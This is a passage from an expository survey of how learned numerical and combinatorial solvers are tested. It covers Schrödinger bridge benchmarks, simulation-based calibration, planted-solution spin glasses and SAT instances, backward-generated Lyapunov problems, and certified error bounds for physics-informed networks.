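| ENOT | 0.4% | 9.4% |
| NOT | 1.1% | 23% |
| FB-SDE-A | 0.6% | 63% |
| FB-SDE-J | 0.1% | 69% |
| DiffSB | 1.0% | 71% |
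| SCONES | 4.2% | 71% |
| EgNOT | 0.3% | 74% |
| Ignoring the start | 0% | 80% |

Most of these solvers look nearly perfect when judged by their arrivals, but five of the eight are only slightly better than a method that ignores the start when judged by the plan. Earlier papers had mostly judged solvers by their arrivals, for example by how realistic the generated images were. Gushchin and colleagues caution that they used the solvers' default settings or tuned them only a little, so a specialist might get better scores.

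A low plan error can also mislead. At ε = 10 the true destinations hardly depend on the start, so the lazy solver, which ignores the start, has a plan error of only 2 to 4 per cent. MLE-SB's error there in 128 dimensions was 12.9 per cent, more than five times the lazy solver's. Plan error also misses some mistakes because it compares only means and covariances. In the one-dimensional example, particles from 0 land in two humps, at 1 and −1. A solver that returned a single broad hump with the same mean and variance would have zero plan error.

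### Solvers built like the test

A few months later, Korotin, Gushchin and Burnaev (2023), who had worked on that benchmark, released LightSB, a solver that beat every earlier score on it. As described in *Light Schrödinger Bridge*, LightSB represents the reward function as a sum of bell curves and fits their positions, widths and weights. Its training objective equals the divergence between the true plan and the learned one, up to a constant, and can be estimated from samples without the true plan. LightSB trains in minutes on an ordinary processor.

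A follow-up solver, LightSB-M, uses the same bell curves with a different training method. *Light and Optimal Schrödinger Bridge Matching* (Gushchin, Kholkin and colleagues, 2024) compares it on the benchmark with two neural solvers, DSBM and SF²M-Sink. The table gives plan errors at ε = 0.1.

| Dimensions | Best solver in the 2023 benchmark | DSBM | SF²M-Sink | LightSB | LightSB-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
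| 2 | 1.94% | 5.2% | 0.54% | 0.03% | 0.04% |
| 16 | 13.7% | 16.8% | 3.7% | 0.08% | 0.18% |
| 64 | 11.7% | 37.3% | 9.5% | 0.28% | 0.77% |
| 128 | 11.4% | 35% | 10.9% | 0.60% | 1.66% |

At 16 dimensions, LightSB's error is about 170 times smaller than that of the best solver in the original study. But the benchmark's reward functions are sums of five bell curves, so LightSB can represent the right answer exactly. Its designers acknowledge that it has "a considerable inductive bias for solving the benchmark".

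On the constructed benchmark in 64 dimensions, EgNOT's plan error was more than 200 times LightSB's, but the two were indistinguishable in accuracy on real data. Korotin and colleagues trained LightSB on gene activity in human cells, sampled on different days, and used the learned paths to predict the distribution of cells on a day in between. With 50 variables, LightSB's prediction had an energy distance, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, of 2.31 ± 0.27, against 2.39 for EgNOT and 2.44 for ENOT. LightSB took about a minute on four processor cores, while EgNOT took 19 minutes on a graphics card.

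The cell data do not show which solver is more accurate, though. Real cells need not follow a Schrödinger bridge, so the score combines the solver's error with the model's error. The score also depends only on the distribution of cells on the middle day, which a solver can get right while getting the plan wrong.

LightSB's benchmark scores are useful mainly as a check on its training code. Jakeman and colleagues recommend checking such code by generating data from a model with random parameters and training a second model of the same form on them. Running LightSB on this benchmark is close to that check. Since LightSB can represent the answer, all of its remaining error must come from the finite sample or the training, and an error under 1 per cent is good evidence that the code works. It is little evidence of how LightSB would perform on a bridge whose reward function is not a sum of a few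 bell curves. LightSB's designers prove that enough bell curves can approximate any bridge between bounded distributions, but the theorem does not give the number needed for a particular problem.

Gushchin and colleagues also ran a check in 2024 that depends less on the shared construction. They prove that LightSB-M should reach the same bridge whichever pairing of starts and arrivals it trains on, so they trained it on a random pairing, an approximate one and the true one. At ε = 1 the three plan errors were nearly identical in every dimension. At ε = 0.1 in 128 dimensions they were 1.66, 1.32 and 1.16 per cent, so the pairing still mattered a little.

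A fairer test would include answers that no solver under test can represent exactly. The reward argument already allows this, since it works for almost any f. In one dimension with ε = 1, for example, take f(y) = −|y|. The distribution of destinations from x then consists of pieces of two bell curves, centred at x − 1 and x + 1, that meet in a sharp corner at zero. No finite sum of bell curves has a corner. Sampling is harder in many dimensions, because without the bell curves a tester generally has to draw the destinations by slow Markov chain simulation. Several families of reward function would be better than one, since a ranking that holds across families is less likely to come from a match between one solver and one test. Every solver would also need comparable tuning, which the 2023 study did not have the resources to do.

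### Discrete states

Gaussian constructions don't make sense for text, molecules and protein sequences, which consist of discrete symbols. *Entering the Era of Discrete Diffusion Models* (Aramayo Carrasco, Ksenofontov and colleagues, 2025) extends the reward argument to such data. Each state is a list of up to 64 symbols, each with 50 possible values. The jitter is a Markov chain in which each symbol may jump at random, either to any other value or mostly to nearby ones. The probability of going from x to y is proportional to the probability of that move under jitter alone, multiplied by a chosen function of y.

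To turn these values into probabilities, a program has to add them up over all 50⁶⁴ states, about 5 × 10¹⁰⁸. Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues choose a function that is a sum of four products, each with one factor per symbol. The total then splits into separate sums for each symbol, so the program needs only about 4 × 64 × 50 = 12,800 terms.

A solver's score measures how closely its distribution for each symbol matches the true one from the same starting state, with 1 for a perfect match. CSBM is an existing neural solver, and α-CSBM is a faster variant. DLightSB, a discrete version of LightSB, is built on the same sum of products as the benchmark. The table shows two of the settings with 64 symbols.

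| Method | Jumps mostly to nearby values | Jumps to any value |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the start | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Treating each symbol separately | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| CSBM | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| α-CSBM | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| DLightSB | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Neither neural solver beat the simple method that treats each symbol separately. DLightSB had the best or tied-best score in eleven of the twelve settings. Aramayo Carrasco and colleagues call it an "oracle-like" method here and say its scores are less informative about solvers in general.

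They also tried to remove DLightSB's advantage by running the benchmark in reverse, from Q to P, because the sum of products describes only the forward direction. The reverse probabilities have no known formula, so they trained a small network to tell true pairs of states from a solver's pairs. The network gave every solver nearly the same high score, including versions of CSBM that had done badly in the forward test, so they discarded the results as uninformative.

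### Simulation-based calibration

In the reverse direction, the tester has one true start for each arrival but no formula for the distribution of starts. Bayesian statisticians are often in the same position. They start with a prior, a distribution for what is known about a parameter θ before seeing any data. A simulator generates data x from a given θ, and the posterior is the distribution of θ given the observed x. A learned Bayesian solver is a network that takes x and returns samples from the posterior. Most simulators have no formula for the posterior, but it is easy to generate a pair of θ and x.

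*Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration* (Talts, Betancourt and colleagues, 2018) describes a test for solvers that sample from a posterior distribution. The tester draws θ from the prior, simulates x from it and gives only x to the solver, which returns, say, 99 samples of θ. The tester then counts how many of those samples are smaller than the true θ, which gives a rank between 0 and 99. If the solver is right, the true θ and the 99 samples are all draws from the same posterior, so each of the 100 ranks is equally likely. After many repetitions, a histogram of the ranks should be flat.

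For example, let θ have a standard normal prior and let x be θ plus standard normal noise. The posterior is normal with mean x/2 and variance ½. Suppose a solver gets the mean right but gives half the correct standard deviation. The true θ then falls outside the solver's central 90 per cent range in 41 per cent of cases instead of 10, and the histogram piles up at both ends.

The test requires thousands of posterior computations, which take a lot of compute with conventional samplers but little with a trained network. However, a learned solver usually trains on pairs from the same simulator the test uses, so a bug in the simulator can go unnoticed, as with manufactured training data.

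A larger weakness is that a solver can pass while ignoring the data. Suppose it returns samples from the prior whatever x is. The true θ also came from the prior, so it and the 99 samples are draws from the same distribution, and the histogram is flat. This is the lazy solver from the bridge example, which has the right overall distribution but no connection between the two ends. A solver that uses half of the measurements correctly and ignores the rest also passes.

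The remedy proposed in *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2023) is to rank a quantity that depends on the data as well as on θ. The paper recommends the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data given the parameter. In the normal example, the likelihood is higher the closer the parameter is to x. The true θ has a higher likelihood than a correct posterior sample half the time, but it has a higher likelihood than a sample from the prior about 70 per cent of the time, because x was simulated from the true θ. A few hundred simulations are enough to reveal the difference.

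Lemos, Coogan and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-Based Accuracy Testing of Posterior Estimators for General Inference*, rank parameters by their distance from a randomly placed reference point. The point's position must depend on x, or a solver that returns the prior will again pass. Another option is to train a classifier to tell true pairs of θ and x from the solver's pairs. This can in principle detect any error, but a pass means little if the classifier is weak, as the reverse test on discrete states shows. One safeguard is to check first that the classifier catches a solver that returns the prior.

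Even with a better quantity to rank, the calibration check averages over all the data sets that the prior and the simulator can produce, so a solver that is too confident for some data and too cautious for others can still have a nearly flat histogram. A scientist with one real data set needs the posterior to be right for that data set, so it helps to repeat the check on simulated data that resemble it.

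## Whether hard problems can be generated with known answers

The constructed tests so far start from an answer and derive the problem from it, which takes far less computation than solving the problem. Scheduling, routing and many other search problems are hard in a different way from differential equations, because the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the size of the problem and no known method always avoids trying a large share of them. When a program quickly generates such a problem along with its answer, the problem may be easy or hard to solve, depending on the kind of test.

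### What a fast generator cannot produce

Satisfiability is the standard example of a hard search problem. A formula consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", where each letter is true or false, and the question is whether some choice of values makes every clause true. Such a choice is a short proof that the answer is yes, because anyone can check it against each clause. NP is the class of yes/no questions for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, so satisfiability is in NP. It is also NP-hard, meaning that a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every question in NP. The class coNP contains the questions for which every "no" has such a proof. Nobody has found short proofs that cover every unsatisfiable formula, and most complexity theorists believe that there are none, which would mean that NP and coNP are different.

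In *It's Not What Machines Can Learn, It's What We Cannot Teach*, Yehuda, Gabel and Schuster (2020) consider a polynomial-time program that generates problems labelled "yes" or "no" for an NP-hard question. The program uses at most polynomially many random bits, and anyone who has the bits from one run can repeat it and get the same problem with the same label. The bits are therefore a short proof of the label, whether it is "yes" or "no", so the task of labelling the program's output is in both NP and coNP. If that task were NP-hard, NP would equal coNP. Unless the two classes are equal, any such program produces an easier task than the original, and there are problems it can never produce with a correct label.

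A program can generate any satisfiable formula by picking values for the variables and writing only clauses that those values make true. A fast generator of unsatisfiable formulas has to miss some, because otherwise its random bits would give every unsatisfiable formula a short proof of unsatisfiability, which most theorists think is impossible. The theorem is therefore a serious obstacle to training or testing a network on yes/no labels, but it matters much less for tests in which every problem has a solution and the solver has to find it.

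Yehuda and colleagues also construct an artificial NP-hard question for which every fast generator is nearly useless, because the label of a long generated problem can almost always be predicted from its first bit. They conjecture that many other NP-hard questions have milder versions of this defect, but they do not prove it for any question that people want answered.

### A network that learned the recipe

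The experiment by Yehuda and colleagues concerns database queries. One query contains another if, on every database, it returns everything the other returns. For instance, a search for customers in Paris contains a search for customers in Paris who bought a bicycle. Deciding containment is NP-complete even for the simple queries they used, which are lists of conditions on two tables.

A theorem prover labelled a small set of seed pairs of queries, and rewrites that preserve the label then turned each pair into 99 more. For example, if one query's results are always contained in the other's, adding a condition to the narrower query can only shrink its results, so the pair stays contained. Five recurrent networks, which read the queries symbol by symbol, each trained on 15 million pairs. They averaged 94.2 per cent on 500,000 new pairs made the same way from new seeds.

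Yehuda and colleagues then used a conventional solver to label two test sets that the rewriting recipe had not produced. One held all 537,477,120 pairs with two conditions in each query. The other held 250,000 pairs with ten conditions in one query and eight in the second. Accuracy was lower on the small pairs and lower again on the large ones. Even the score on the small pairs overstates how well the networks did, because always answering "not contained" would have been right more than 90 per cent of the time.

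They conclude that the networks had exploited some property of the recipe, but they do not identify it. The list of rewrites suggests that it may be the number of conditions and variables in each query. The recipe adds conditions and merges variables in the first query of contained pairs and in the second query of the other pairs. Each new pair starts from the previous one, so these changes accumulate over the 99 rounds, and a network could probably get many labels right from these counts.

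The experiment illustrates the danger of generating a test set with the same recipe as the training set. It does not test the theorem, because the theorem is about how difficulty grows with size, and a solver could label every pair here. Part of the drop may also come from size, since the large pairs had as many conditions in both queries as the training range allowed.

### Easier does not mean easy

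The theorem places generated tasks in a lower class than NP-hard ones, but some tasks in that class are still too hard for every known algorithm. Someone who multiplies two random 300-digit primes knows the factors of the product, but there is no known way to recover them from the product in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. The yes/no version of the problem, whether the product has a prime factor below a given number, is in both NP and coNP, because the factors prove the answer either way.

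Hardness in the theorem also refers to worst cases. An NP-hard question may have very few hard instances, but a tester cares how hard the typical generated problem is. Russell Impagliazzo surveys the study of typical hardness in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995). He explains that generating hard problems with their solutions is possible exactly when one-way functions exist. These are functions that are quick to compute but hard to invert for typical inputs.

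A fast program can generate hard problems with known solutions exactly when one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are quick to compute but hard to invert. Suppose a fast program turns random bits into a problem and its solution, and the problems are typically hard. The function from the bits to the problem alone is quick to compute. Anyone who could invert it could find bits that produce a given problem, run the program on them, and read off a solution. Since the problems are hard to solve, the function must be hard to invert. Conversely, anyone with a one-way function can make a hard problem with a known solution by choosing a random input, publishing the output, and asking for any input that produces it.

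Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also show that P ≠ NP. A tester therefore cannot prove that generated problems are hard, and has to rely on the fact that people have tried to solve them and failed. That evidence is strong for factoring, which people have attacked for decades, and weak for a new way of generating problems. Impagliazzo described a possible world, Pessiland, in which typical problems are hard but one-way functions do not exist, so people could generate hard problems but not together with their answers.

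### Hiding an answer in a spin glass

Physicists have invented several generators of this kind for spin glasses. A spin glass is a set of variables called spins, each +1 or −1, with couplings between some pairs. The energy of a state is

−Σ Jᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ

where Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the coupling between spins i and j. A positive coupling lowers the energy when its two spins are equal, and a negative one does so when they differ. If two of the three couplings in a triangle are positive and one is negative, no state satisfies all three, a conflict that physicists call frustration. Finding a state of lowest energy, a ground state, is NP-hard in general, and many practical optimisation problems translate into this form. Anyone can compute the energy of a proposed state, but showing that no other state has a lower one is generally hard. A planted solution, an answer that the maker chooses first and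 hides in the problem, removes this difficulty.

Much of this work came from efforts to test whether D-Wave's quantum annealers, machines built to find ground states, beat ordinary computers. In *Probing for quantum speedup in spin glass problems with planted solutions* (2015), Hen, Job and colleagues planted answers with frustrated loops. They chose a random state and traced random closed loops along the machine's wiring. On each loop, they set every coupling so that the chosen state satisfied it, then reversed one, so that no state could satisfy the whole loop. A loop of eight couplings of strength 1, for example, has a minimum energy of −6, with seven couplings satisfied and one not, and the chosen state reaches it. Because the chosen state minimizes the energy of every loop, it also minimizes their sum.

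Where loops overlap, their couplings add up, which hides the individual loops. The number of loops per spin controls the difficulty. Few loops produce little conflict, while with very many, each coupling agrees with the planted state in most of the loops that pass through it, so the signs of the summed couplings reveal that state. Among problems built from long loops, the hardest had about 0.17 loops per spin, judged by the median time a specialised conventional algorithm needed. The D-Wave machine solved even these in about 10 milliseconds, compared with about 100 for random problems in an earlier study. Simulated annealing is a standard search method that makes random changes and gradually stops accepting those that raise the energy. The time it needed grew faster with problem size than it had on the random problems.

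Harder problems can be searched for directly. In *Practical engineering of hard spin-glass instances*, Marshall, Martin-Mayor and Hen (2016) started with problems that had planted answers, repeatedly replaced one loop with another, and mostly kept the changes that made a fast solver slower. After 2,000 steps, the solver took about four times as long on average. The same approach made random problems without planted answers roughly 30 times harder, although they did not tune the search for planted problems.

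Patch planting produces larger problems with known answers. In *Patch-planting spin-glass solution for benchmarking*, Wang, Mandrà and Katzgraber (2017) solve small patches of a spin glass separately, then join them with couplings that the patch solutions satisfy. The joined solutions form a ground state of the whole because every patch and every seam already has its lowest possible energy. But because the planted solution satisfies every coupling along the seams, the problem is usually easier than a random one of the same size.

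They measure difficulty with population annealing, which cools many copies of a system together and repeatedly replaces high-energy copies with duplicates of low-energy ones. If nearly all the survivors descend from a few of the original copies, most starting points led to dead ends and the problem is hard for this kind of search. Larger patches gave harder problems by this measure. They then ran 1,000 problems of each kind on a D-Wave machine with 1,097 working qubits. The patched problems in this test were the hardest tenth of those they had generated.

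| Problems | Never solved by the machine | Average success rate per run |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 83% | 0.002% |
| Two patches | 78% | 0.001% |
| Three patches | 19% | 0.12% |
| Four patches | 1% | 1.3% |

With two patches, the selected problems were about as hard as random ones. With four patches, the machine succeeded over 600 times as often on the selected problems as on the random ones, even though the selected problems were the hardest of their kind.

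Perera, Hamze and colleagues (2019), in *Computational hardness of spin-glass problems with tile-planted solutions*, used much smaller pieces. They colour the squares of a spin grid like a chessboard and treat the four couplings around each black square as a tile, with its own small problem. Neighbouring tiles share a corner spin but no coupling. In each tile, one coupling of strength 1 conflicts with the planted state, and the other three have strength 1 or 2. A tile's best states break exactly one coupling of strength 1, so a tile with one such coupling has one best state and a tile with four has four, not counting the mirror images made by reversing every spin, which have the same energy. The planted state is always among the best. To disguise it, the maker flips a random set of its spins and reverses the couplings between flipped and unflipped spins.

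On grids of 32 × 32 spins, tiles with three or four weak couplings made problems clearly easier than random spin glasses. Tiles with two weak couplings made the hardest problems, comparable to the hardest random ones. Mixing tile types produced further peaks in difficulty, at about the same proportions for population annealing, simulated annealing and simulated quantum annealing. However, because the grid is planar, a specialized method can solve all of these problems exactly in polynomial time. Agreement among similar search methods therefore does not show that a problem is hard for other methods. Perera and colleagues chose the planar grid so that they could explore many mixtures. The same construction works in three dimensions, where the specialized method is not available.

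*Wishart planted ensemble* (Hamze, Raymond and colleagues, 2020) constructs problems around a known answer. The method chooses a state of N spins, called the planted state, and then draws M lists of N random numbers, adjusting each list so that it sums to zero when every number takes the sign of its spin. If the planted state is (+, −, +, −), the list (3, 5, 4, 2) qualifies, because 3 − 5 + 4 − 2 = 0. Any other state's signs can be applied to the lists in the same way, and the state's energy is, up to a constant, the sum of the squares of the M totals. This sum is zero for the planted state and can't be lower for any other. Multiplying out the squares gives ordinary couplings between pairs of spins. A solver has to find signs that make every list sum to zero.

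The ratio of lists (M) to spins (N) sets the difficulty. With nearly as many lists as spins, ordinary linear algebra recovers the hidden state from the lists. With a single list stored to normal computer precision, a huge number of other states balance it almost exactly, so finding one is easy. Difficulty peaks in between. With 32 spins, the peak came at three lists, where a leading search method typically took about five minutes, longer than a modern processor would need to try all two billion or so distinct states. With 64 spins, the method failed to find even an approximate answer in about 11 hours. When there are fewer lists than spins, disordered states remain stable however far the system cools, so gradually lowering the energy does not guide a search toward the answer. Hamze and colleagues stress that by hardness they mean the typical difficulty for search methods, which has no bearing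 on worst cases. Few quantum annealers suit these problems, because every spin interacts with every other.

### Quiet planting

Planting an answer often makes a problem easier, because the way the problem is built reveals information about the answer. In satisfiability with three letters per clause, a program can plant an answer by writing random clauses that the answer makes true. Each entry in a clause is a letter or its negation, so any three letters can form eight clauses. The planted answer rules out only the clause whose three entries are all false. Among the other seven, a given letter's entry is true in four and false in three, so if a letter appears in 100 clauses, its entry will be true in about 57 of them. A solver can therefore count each letter's entries and choose the value that makes most of them true, which is right about 91 per cent of the time with 100 clauses per letter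 and about 99.8 per cent with 400.

Quiet planting hides an answer in a problem so that the problem looks like one with no planted answer. *Hiding Quiet Solutions in Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Krzakala and Zdeborová, 2009) shows that this takes almost no extra work in graph colouring, where the task is to colour the points of a network so that no linked pair shares a colour. The method gives each point a random colour, then adds random links between points of different colours. The links carry no sign that could favour one colour, so counting them does not reveal the planted colouring. If the average number of links per point stays below a certain threshold, large planted networks have the same properties as purely random ones. A standard search program performed similarly on planted and random networks of 100,000 points.

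That equivalence is the closest result in this area to the theorem that makes manufactured solutions useful for grid solvers. If a solver almost always succeeds on large planted networks below the threshold, where the tester knows the answers, it will almost always succeed on random networks with the same density of links, even though their answers are unknown. The result covers only random networks, so it doesn't apply to problems such as timetables or road maps.

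As links are added to a five-colour problem, purely random networks stop having any valid colouring at just under 14 links per point on average, but planted networks still have one. From there up to 16 links, Krzakala and Zdeborová could not find a colouring with any of the leading algorithms they tried. Above 16, belief propagation, which repeatedly updates the estimate of each point's colour from the estimates for its neighbours, recovers the planted colouring. With three colours, planted problems are easy at every density.

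The same simple recipe does not work for satisfiability, where negations leave traces of the planted solution. *Reweighted belief propagation and quiet planting for random K-SAT* (2012) gives a more careful procedure that works below a threshold density of clauses. Zdeborová and Krzakala (2009), in *Quiet Planting in the Locked Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, extended quiet planting to problems whose solutions lie far apart instead of in clusters, so a search method has no nearby solutions to work from.

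A recipe that hides the planted answer from one kind of solver can reveal it to another. If the program writes only clauses in which one or all three entries are true under the planted answer, each letter's entry is true exactly half the time, so counting letters fails, and so does counting pairs of letters. But each clause has an odd number of true entries, which gives an equation in the arithmetic of odd and even numbers. Somebody who knows or guesses the recipe can quickly solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, the method schoolchildren use for simultaneous equations.

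Ahmadi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026), in *Quiet Planting for k-SAT, Multiple Solutions of Arbitrary Geometry*, generalise this construction to hide several answers at once, with any chosen pattern of differences between them. They prove limits on how well any algorithm that uses only statistical averages over the clauses can tell such formulas from random ones. This class covers many standard methods, including simulated annealing. Elimination still breaks their formulas, but they say that a little noise prevents it. A maker could add noise by including a few clauses with two true entries. The planted answer still satisfies these clauses but violates the corresponding equations. A US defence research programme has used these formulas to test solvers.

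Problems with planted answers would be a natural test for neural optimisers. Zeng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing p-spin models through hypergraph neural networks and deep reinforcement learning*, trained a network called PLANCK on small spin glasses whose couplings join more than two spins. It outperformed leading annealing methods on systems orders of magnitude larger. *Graph neural networks and the energetic cavity method for combinatorial optimization* (2026) also trains on freshly generated random problems, and estimates each method's quality by averaging over 100 of them. Neither approach needs labelled answers for training, so the theorem about labelled generators is no obstacle to either. At large sizes, a planted answer would show how far a method is from the lowest energy, which a comparison with another method does not. The planting method would need to be chosen carefully,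 because Krzakala and Zdeborová note that one natural way of planting answers in models like PLANCK's reduces to linear equations.

### Backward generation and Lyapunov functions

Backward generation means sampling answers and deriving the problems from them, usually to make training data. François Charton and Guillaume Lample used it to train a network to find formulas for integrals. They differentiated random functions and trained the network to recover the originals. According to Yehuda and colleagues, Ernest Davis objected that problems made this way are not diverse and that the relative sizes of question and answer may reveal information.

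Alfarano, Charton and Hayat (2024), in *Global Lyapunov functions*, applied backward generation to a problem with no general method of solution. The problem is to determine whether a system that changes over time according to dx/dt = f(x), where x is a list of quantities, stays near its resting point at zero if it starts near it. Lyapunov proved in 1892 that it does if there is a function V that is zero at the resting point and positive everywhere else, grows without limit far away, and never increases as the system moves. The last condition is ∇V · f ≤ 0, where ∇V lists V's rate of change with respect to each quantity in x. Existing solvers can find such functions for some small systems of polynomial equations.

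It is easy to work backwards from V to a system. Setting f = −∇V meets the condition, but the network would then only have to integrate f to recover V. Alfarano and colleagues multiply each entry of −∇V by the square of a random function, which cannot change its sign, and add random multiples of vectors perpendicular to ∇V, which contribute nothing to ∇V · f. With V = x² + 2y², for example, ∇V is (2x, 4y), and a perpendicular vector is (4y, −2x). Leaving −∇V as it is and adding x times the perpendicular vector gives

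dx/dt = −2x + 4xy,  dy/dt = −4y − 2x²

Along any path of this system, V changes at the rate −4x² − 16y², which is never positive. V can't be read directly from the two equations.

They took several more precautions to keep the network from reading the answer off the equations. Perpendicular vectors of length one would have put the length of ∇V into the equations, so they used simpler vectors without that factor. They expanded and simplified every system, because an unsimplified system could reveal its answer, just as (X − 3)(X − 5)(X − 7) shows that its roots are 3, 5 and 7. They also squared only small random functions of low degree, because otherwise the largest terms in each equation would have pointed to the squared part.

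They trained a transformer, the type of network behind chatbots, on a million polynomial systems of this kind. A system has many valid Lyapunov functions, so they checked the network's answers with separate software instead of comparing them with the stored ones. They counted a problem as solved if any of 50 attempts passed. To make forward-generated tests, they drew random polynomial systems and kept those that a conventional solver could solve, which took roughly 150 to 220 times as much computing per system as backward generation. One forward test required Lyapunov functions, and another required barrier functions, a weaker version that may also be zero away from the resting point.

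| Training data | New backward-generated systems | Forward-generated, Lyapunov | Forward-generated, barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One million backward-generated systems | 100% | 73% | 35% |
| The same plus 300 forward-generated barrier examples | 99% | 83% | 89% |

Alfarano and colleagues argue that a network that had only learned to reverse the generation procedure would score near zero on the forward-generated systems, and the score of 73 per cent is good evidence that the network learned more than that. But its near-perfect score on backward-generated systems was a poor guide to its performance on other systems. Adding 300 examples, 0.03 per cent of the training data, raised the barrier score from 35 to 89 per cent but hardly changed the score on backward-generated systems. The forward tests are also biased, because they contain only systems of two or three equations that an existing solver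 had already handled.

A final test used random systems that nobody had solved, excluding those that are plainly unstable. The network trained with the extra examples found Lyapunov functions for 11.8 per cent of polynomial systems with two or three equations, against 1.1 per cent for the conventional solver and 4.3 per cent for the best rival neural tool. A network trained on non-polynomial systems as well found them for 12.7 per cent of random non-polynomial systems, for which no general algorithm exists. A smaller network trained only on backward-generated systems solved 100 per cent of new systems of the same kind, but only 2.3 per cent of the random polynomial systems with two or three equations. When barrier examples made up 0.1 per cent of its training data, it solved 9.2 per cent of those random systems. Nobody knows how many of the random systems are stable, so the highest achievable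 score on this test is unknown.

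## Checks that need no known answer

Alfarano and colleagues could test their network on systems that nobody had solved, because software can check a proposed Lyapunov function directly. Approximate solutions of differential equations allow a weaker check, because a tester can measure the residual without a reference answer. The residual of a learned solver is never exactly zero, though, so the tester has to find out how large an error in the solution that residual allows. Richardson extrapolation does not apply, because a network has no grid to refine.

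### From the residual to the error

Suppose a network returns the temperature û for the steadily warmed bar, −u″ = f, with the correct temperatures at both ends. Its residual is R = −û″ − f. Subtracting the exact equation shows that the error E = û − u satisfies −E″ = R, so, as with the grid program, the error is the temperature that a heater of strength R would produce. Since a uniform heater of strength 1 warms the bar by at most 1/8,

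largest error ≤ (1/8) × largest residual

and a residual that never exceeds 0.001 guarantees an error of at most 0.000125, whether or not anybody knows u.

The 1/8 is a stability constant, a number that converts the size of the residual into a limit on the error. It belongs to the equation and its boundary conditions, so no amount of training improves it, and for some equations it is enormous. Take

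u′ = k(u − cos t) − sin t, with u(0) = 1

The solution is cos t for every k, because the bracket is then zero and both sides equal −sin t. Now suppose a network starts at the right value and has a constant residual of 0.001 from t = 0 to t = 1. Its error obeys E′ = kE + 0.001, which gives

E(t) = 0.001 × (exp(kt) − 1) / k

The exact solution and the residual are the same for k = 10 and k = −10. At t = 1, where the exact solution is 0.54, the error is about 2.2 for k = 10 and 0.0001 for k = −10, a factor of about 22,000.

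When k is positive, solutions that start close to cos t move away from it, and when k is negative they move back towards it. With k = 10, a violation of the equation at the start contributes 22,000 times as much to the final error as an equal one at the end, but a PINN's training loss weights both equally. If the run continued to t = 2, the error would reach about 48,500. Standard PINN training therefore does not control the error. *Neural functional a posteriori error estimates* (2024) makes the same point.

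Huseynov, Ahmadova and Bashirov (2026), in *Reliable Error Estimation for PINNs*, prove a general version for systems of ordinary differential equations, which involve rates of change in time only. Let μ be the fastest rate at which two solutions in the region of interest can separate, relative to the distance between them, and let δ(s) be an upper limit on the residual at time s. Then

error at t ≤ exp(μt) × (error at the start) + ∫₀ᵗ exp(μ(t − s)) δ(s) ds

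In the cos t example μ is k, and this limit equals the true error.

### Averages that hide large violations

The error limit for the bar used the largest residual, but training a PINN usually minimizes the mean squared residual. For the bar this matters little, because the largest error is at most 0.144 times the root-mean-square residual. In many dimensions, a small average can hide a very large residual. In 100 dimensions, a block half as wide as the domain in each direction fills about 8 × 10⁻³¹ of the volume. A residual of one million throughout that block would add less than 10⁻¹⁸ to the mean square, and random training points would almost certainly miss the block.

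In *Is L² Physics-Informed Loss Always Suitable for Training Physics-Informed Neural Network?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved that a small loss does not always mean a small error for Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman (HJB) equations, which arise in optimal control. Their losses add up the p-th power of the residual, where p = 2 is the usual choice. For some HJB equation in n variables, and any p up to n/4, there are smooth functions that meet the end condition exactly and have an arbitrarily small loss, yet lie arbitrarily far from the solution. This result covers the squared loss when there are eight or more variables. A second theorem shows that a small loss does guarantee a small error if p is large enough. For an equation with a squared gradient and 100 variables, p has to be at least 50.

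Their remedy is to train on points where the residual is large. At each step the program picks random points, moves each 20 times in the direction that increases the residual, and then adjusts the network to reduce the residual at the new points. It does the same for the end condition. They tested this on the 100-variable HJB problem from Han and colleagues and measured the average error over a whole region of space and time.

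| Training loss | Error with 100 variables |
|---|---|
| Squared residual | 3.47% |
| Fourth power | 2.42% |
| Eighth power | 53.55% |
| Sixteenth power | 113.24% |
| Worst points | 0.27% |

With 250 variables, the worst-point method cut the error from 6.74 to 0.95 per cent. The losses with high powers did badly because the theorem applies only when the loss is small, and Wang and colleagues found that training could not make those losses small.

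The experiment is only loosely connected to the first theorem, which proves that functions with a tiny loss can be arbitrarily wrong but not that training ever finds them. The experiment's error of 3.47 per cent is far from arbitrarily large. The search for the worst points also starts from random ones, so it can miss a narrow violation. But the second theorem gives a good reason to report the largest residual a tester can find as well as the average.

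### Certified bounds

A residual may be small at every sampled point and large in between. *Pointwise Error Estimates for Numerical Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) formalises this limitation. Its bounds are on the distance to the solution of a discrete numerical system, so the gap between that system and the differential equation has to be bounded separately.

Interval arithmetic can bound the residual over a whole interval of time, not just at sampled times. The computer calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up so that the final range always contains the true value. Given the times from 0 to 0.1, it returns a range that contains the residual at all of them. If that range is too wide to be conclusive, the program splits the time interval in half and repeats the calculation on each half.

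*Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Eiras, Bibi and colleagues, 2023) uses a method called ∂-CROWN to bound the residual of a trained PINN over the whole continuous domain. The paper applies the method to Burgers', Schrödinger's, Allen–Cahn and diffusion–sorption equations, and compares the resulting bound to the tolerance of a conventional solver. Turning this residual bound into a bound on the error also requires a stability constant.

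Several groups have supplied both parts for particular classes of equation. Hillebrecht and Unger's *Certified machine learning* (2022) derives an upper bound on a PINN's error for ordinary differential equations, and a 2022 sequel with the same main title extends this to linear PDEs. Ernst, Rekatsinas and Urban's *A posteriori certification of PDE approximations with particular application to neural networks* (2025) computes both lower and upper bounds for elliptic and parabolic equations. It handles awkwardly shaped domains by relating them to simpler ones on which fast conventional solvers run. *Trustworthy AI in numerics* (2025) develops residual-based verification algorithms, including rigorous ways to integrate a network and its derivatives.

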